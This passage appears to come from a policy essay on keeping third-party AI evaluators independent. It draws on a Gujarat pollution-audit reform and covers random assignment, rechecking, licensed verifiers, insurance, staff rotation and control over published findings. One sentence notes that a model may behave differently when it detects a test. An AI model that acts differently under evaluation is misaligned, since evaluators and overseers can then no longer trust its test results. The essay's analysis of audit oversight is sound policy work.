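- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the rechecks earned more.

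Late in the second year, the researchers also rechecked some plants under the old system to compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution. For soot and dust, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but the researchers found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. Auditors tended to place false readings just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

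The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement didn't come only from finding more honest auditors.

Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties. The effect on air pollution was small and could have been due to chance, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

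The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but they began at the same time for every plant in the reformed group.

Under the old system, plants in Gujarat paid about $480 for an audit, but doing one properly cost around $800 at a typical textile factory. Many auditors had apparently been skipping measurements and making up the numbers. The new fee was $900. A short testing period in AI resembles a low audit fee, since both leave an evaluator without the means to do the work. OpenAI gave SecureBio four days to test Astra, and independence would not have helped SecureBio much with so little time.

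Auditors in Gujarat also had to recommend ways for plants to control their pollution, and the reform didn't change this. They reported far more honestly even though the same people still did both jobs. In that setting, the plants' power to choose and pay their auditors apparently did more harm than the mixing of roles. But the auditors made only three one-day visits a year and were never as involved in a plant's design as some AI evaluators are in a developer's safeguards.

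The Gujarat result would be harder to repeat in AI. Anyone with the right equipment can measure soot, but evaluators disagree about how to measure deception, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms for hundreds of plants, while AI has a few dozen evaluators, fewer of whom can do any particular job. The Gujarat regulator could also cut off a plant's water and electricity, so owners had good reason to care about an honest report.

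Rechecking may be the easiest part to copy. A second evaluator could examine a random fifth of the transcripts behind a report, or rerun a fifth of its tests. Developers would have to give the second evaluator access, and the first would have to keep records good enough for someone else to repeat the work.

### When shading a report pays

The following illustration uses invented figures to show how assignment and rechecking work together. Suppose an evaluator is deciding whether to shade a report, or make it kinder to the developer than the evidence warrants. Let R be the repeat business gained by shading, p the probability that someone detects it, and L the loss if that happens, including fines and other clients. A purely selfish evaluator will shade the report if:

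R > p × L

Suppose the next contract is worth $250,000, and shading the findings raises the evaluator's chance of getting it from 10% to 90%. The expected gain from shading, R, is then 80% of $250,000, or $200,000. If the chance of being caught, p, is 10%, the loss from being caught, L, must reach $2 million to make shading unprofitable. An evaluator with only $1 million to lose would still gain on average by shading, however severe the official penalty.

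| Arrangement | R | p | Loss needed to deter shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses the evaluator | $200,000 | 10% | $2 million |
| The developer chooses, with much more rechecking | $200,000 | 40% | $500,000 |
| Random choice among ten evaluators, but the developer can reject a critic | $25,000 | 10% | $250,000 |
| Random choice among ten evaluators, with no say for the developer | $0 | 10% | Any loss at all |

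Under fully random assignment, each of the ten evaluators has a 10% chance of the next contract, regardless of what it wrote in its last report. An evaluator gains nothing by shading its findings, so R is zero. If the developer can reject evaluators who criticised it, a critic loses that 10% chance, which is worth $25,000.

Random assignment doesn't stop a developer from offering an auditor a bribe or a job, so somebody still has to check the auditor's work. Rechecking alone is weak because, as Duflo and colleagues point out, an auditor with a reputation for leniency will keep attracting clients as long as clients can choose their auditor. Even a randomly assigned auditor may skip some of the work if the fee doesn't cover an honest audit.

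Much shading may be unconscious, although the formula treats it as a calculation. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests can't remain impartial even if they try. A bigger fine won't correct a bias the evaluator doesn't notice. Rechecking can at least reveal it, and a newly assigned evaluator has had less time to develop it.

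The formula also leaves out self-review, the risk that evaluators may defend their own advice even with no prospect of another contract. Nor does it include access, which matters more than fees to an evaluator such as METR. Assigning evaluators at random would remove the pressure to protect access only if developers had to admit whoever was chosen and give every evaluator the same access.

### Licensed verification organisations

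Several American proposals would have governments license private bodies, often called independent verification organisations, to check AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who proposed a market of private regulators under government supervision. The policy writer Dean Ball developed a version that the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. Certification is voluntary for companies in the version Fathom promotes.

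Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than government agencies and can update their standards faster. Connecticut has begun a pilot with up to five such bodies. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have a licensed verifier assess them every six months, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

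The main objection is that developers would typically still choose and pay the verifier, so verifiers could win business by being lenient as easily as by being skilled. A credit-rating study cited by Duflo and colleagues compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. The gap between their ratings was larger where the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

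Gujarat's old system already licensed auditors, who had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for inaccurate reports, yet false readings were common. A licence does little unless the licensing body checks the work and punishes bad audits. Brundage and colleagues want a body to do this for AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies.

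There is some evidence that inspections help. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors whom the American board could inspect with those in countries whose governments blocked inspections. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, but this study is closer to the problem in AI than the studies of consulting fees are.

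Some versions would also protect certified developers from lawsuits. This would encourage developers to volunteer for certification, but it would also give them more reason to look for a lenient verifier, because approval would be more valuable. In Connecticut, certification will help a company in court without fully shielding it, which seems wiser.

Verifiers who set the technical standards would also have to judge whether those standards were adequate. Kalkar and colleagues propose that lawmakers decide which systems need outside verification and that verifiers apply the criteria they are given. Each finding would cover only a particular version of a system and a particular use. That would stop developers from applying a favourable result to a later model, but it would require many more assessments.

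### Insurers in place of hired auditors

AI Frontiers proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates the danger may have to pay for the harm, so it has a reason to want an accurate assessment. It could send its own experts or hire evaluators, who would answer to the insurer rather than the developer.

Insurers have long influenced how their customers behave. The Institute for Law & AI explains that insurers want fewer losses on the policies they have sold, and that lower risks let them offer cheaper cover and win more customers. Car insurers, for example, run safety training and use devices to monitor driving. Trout, Dattani and Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that America's first mutual fire insurer, founded in Philadelphia in 1752, encouraged people to build with brick. All three work for the AI Underwriting Company,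 which has a commercial interest in AI insurance.

Insurance deals with self-review better than most of the other proposals. An insurer might recommend a safeguard and later decide whether it works, but if it judges its own advice too favorably, it may have to pay for the resulting harm. An insurer can therefore combine the two roles with less danger than an evaluator who loses nothing when a safeguard fails.

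The weak point is that insurers may not be able to judge the risk. They have little history to learn from, and Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on the best way to model AI's gravest risks. The usual methods in nuclear power and aviation depend on engineers listing most of the ways a system might fail, which nobody can yet do for a general-purpose model.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers often can't see which models their customers use, or whether promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify customers' security. Insurers could price that risk without doing much to reduce it.

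Many insurers would rather not insure AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. If insurance were compulsory and nobody would sell it, developers would have to stop work or persuade the government to waive the rule.

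The worst disasters are the hardest to insure. An insurer with $10 billion goes bankrupt whether a catastrophe costs $20 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between them. A government could cover losses above a limit, but taxpayers would then carry the risks that most need careful assessment.

Insurers don't normally publish what they learn about their customers. After an accident, an insurer facing a large claim might prefer that damaging evidence stayed private. Insurance could give developers a strong reason to accept thorough assessments, but the public would still need someone else to report the results. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supporting the FRONTIER Act says that insurers lack a trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risks. For now, insurance looks more like a supplement to public audits than a replacement.

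### Shares, job moves and rotation

Evaluators can have personal ties to a developer even if their employer has none. Many AI experts own shares in companies they used to work for, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning any shares in the company they audit. Other team members could keep theirs but would have to disclose them.

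That compromise keeps more experts available, but it could leave a shareholder doing the most important technical work. A better rule would also keep shareholders away from any finding that could noticeably affect the company's value.

Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. Sarbanes-Oxley imposes a one-year wait in some cases when an auditor's employee takes a senior finance job at a client. Brundage and colleagues want such periods in both directions, because an evaluator who hopes to join a developer may go easy on it, and a former employee of the developer may judge work they helped do.

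The authors estimate that probably only a few hundred people were working full-time on frontier safety evaluation in January 2026, so making former employees wait a long time before they can audit could exclude many of the best-qualified people. The authors suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks for an audit that someone else leads. A lead auditor who knew much less than the specialist might approve the specialist's conclusions without checking them. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings would give them a reason to check more carefully, and has improved results in financial auditing.

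Rotation limits how long an evaluator can stay with one developer. Koivula and Tlaie propose it for AI, citing British rules for listed companies. Rotation would limit familiarity, as it does with bank examiners, and would also reduce self-review, because a new evaluator has no past recommendations to defend. In the United States, three former heads of the securities regulator argued that listed companies should have to change audit firms regularly, but Congress required only that the partners in charge rotate.

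Gujarat's old system also had a rotation rule, which barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet false reports were common. Rotation does little if the company still picks the replacement. For AI, it would make more sense to rotate the people who retest repairs and let others stay long enough to learn how the developer works.

### Control over reports

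A developer that can't choose its evaluator may still be able to delay, soften or bury the findings. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by researchers at GovAI, set out terms to prevent this for evaluators who work inside a developer:

- Evaluators publish a detailed report at least every three months, covering their findings, evidence, uncertainties and any recommendations the developer hasn't acted on.
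- The developer sees the report first and can redact narrow kinds of sensitive information, but the evaluator keeps editorial control and says whether the redactions affect the conclusions.
- A senior employee is formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the developer's response.
- Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body and, as the system matures, to a government body if other measures fail.
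- The developer publishes which recommendations it will adopt, with a plan, and later reports on its progress.

Readers could see much of the evaluator's influence in the published response. If a developer adopted six recommendations in March and the same evaluator praised the new safeguards in June, readers would know that the evaluator was partly judging its own advice. They would learn more if evaluators also published their verdicts from before and after revisions, as METR has done with Anthropic.

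These terms have drawbacks for developers. Outsiders may see valuable secrets or discover misconduct, and the work takes time from busy staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts, vetting evaluators and naming an employee to coordinate the work. They also mention supervising evaluators' activity. Supervising only the use of sensitive files, and leaving interviews private, would protect most secrets and interfere less with the assessment.

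Quarterly reports are frequent by the standards of financial auditing but slow for AI. OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra, for example, could easily have fallen between two reports. The evaluators' route to the board would matter more in such a case, provided they could use it without waiting for the next report.

The paper leaves the self-review problem largely unsolved. It recommends that embedded assessments run continuously, so that evaluators can test whether repairs keep working. Over a few years, a resident team could find most of a developer's faults, recommend many of the repairs and then judge all of those repairs. The paper also suggests involving several evaluation organisations where a team lacks expertise. Developers could use the same arrangement to have each repair retested by an organisation that had not recommended it.

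Kalkar and colleagues object to embedding more generally, because evaluators work on the company's terms and may come to serve its needs first. They want evaluations that also serve the hospitals, banks and other organisations that use AI, which need to know how a system performs in their own setting. A team watching a developer's training runs may never examine that. But only someone with access to the developer can check how it monitors its own agents.

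Brundage and colleagues add two useful rules. The first would let companies correct errors and respond to draft findings at fixed points, with auditors recording what was said. Under the second, auditors would count a refusal of access against a company unless it had a good reason, as financial auditors may do when a client withholds evidence. Companies would then have less to gain by hiding a bad result.

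Nobody appears to have tested these reporting rules in AI, and experience in Gujarat suggests they would not be enough by themselves. Under the old system there, auditors already sent their reports to the regulator as well as to the plant. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, the readings were often false, and the regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.
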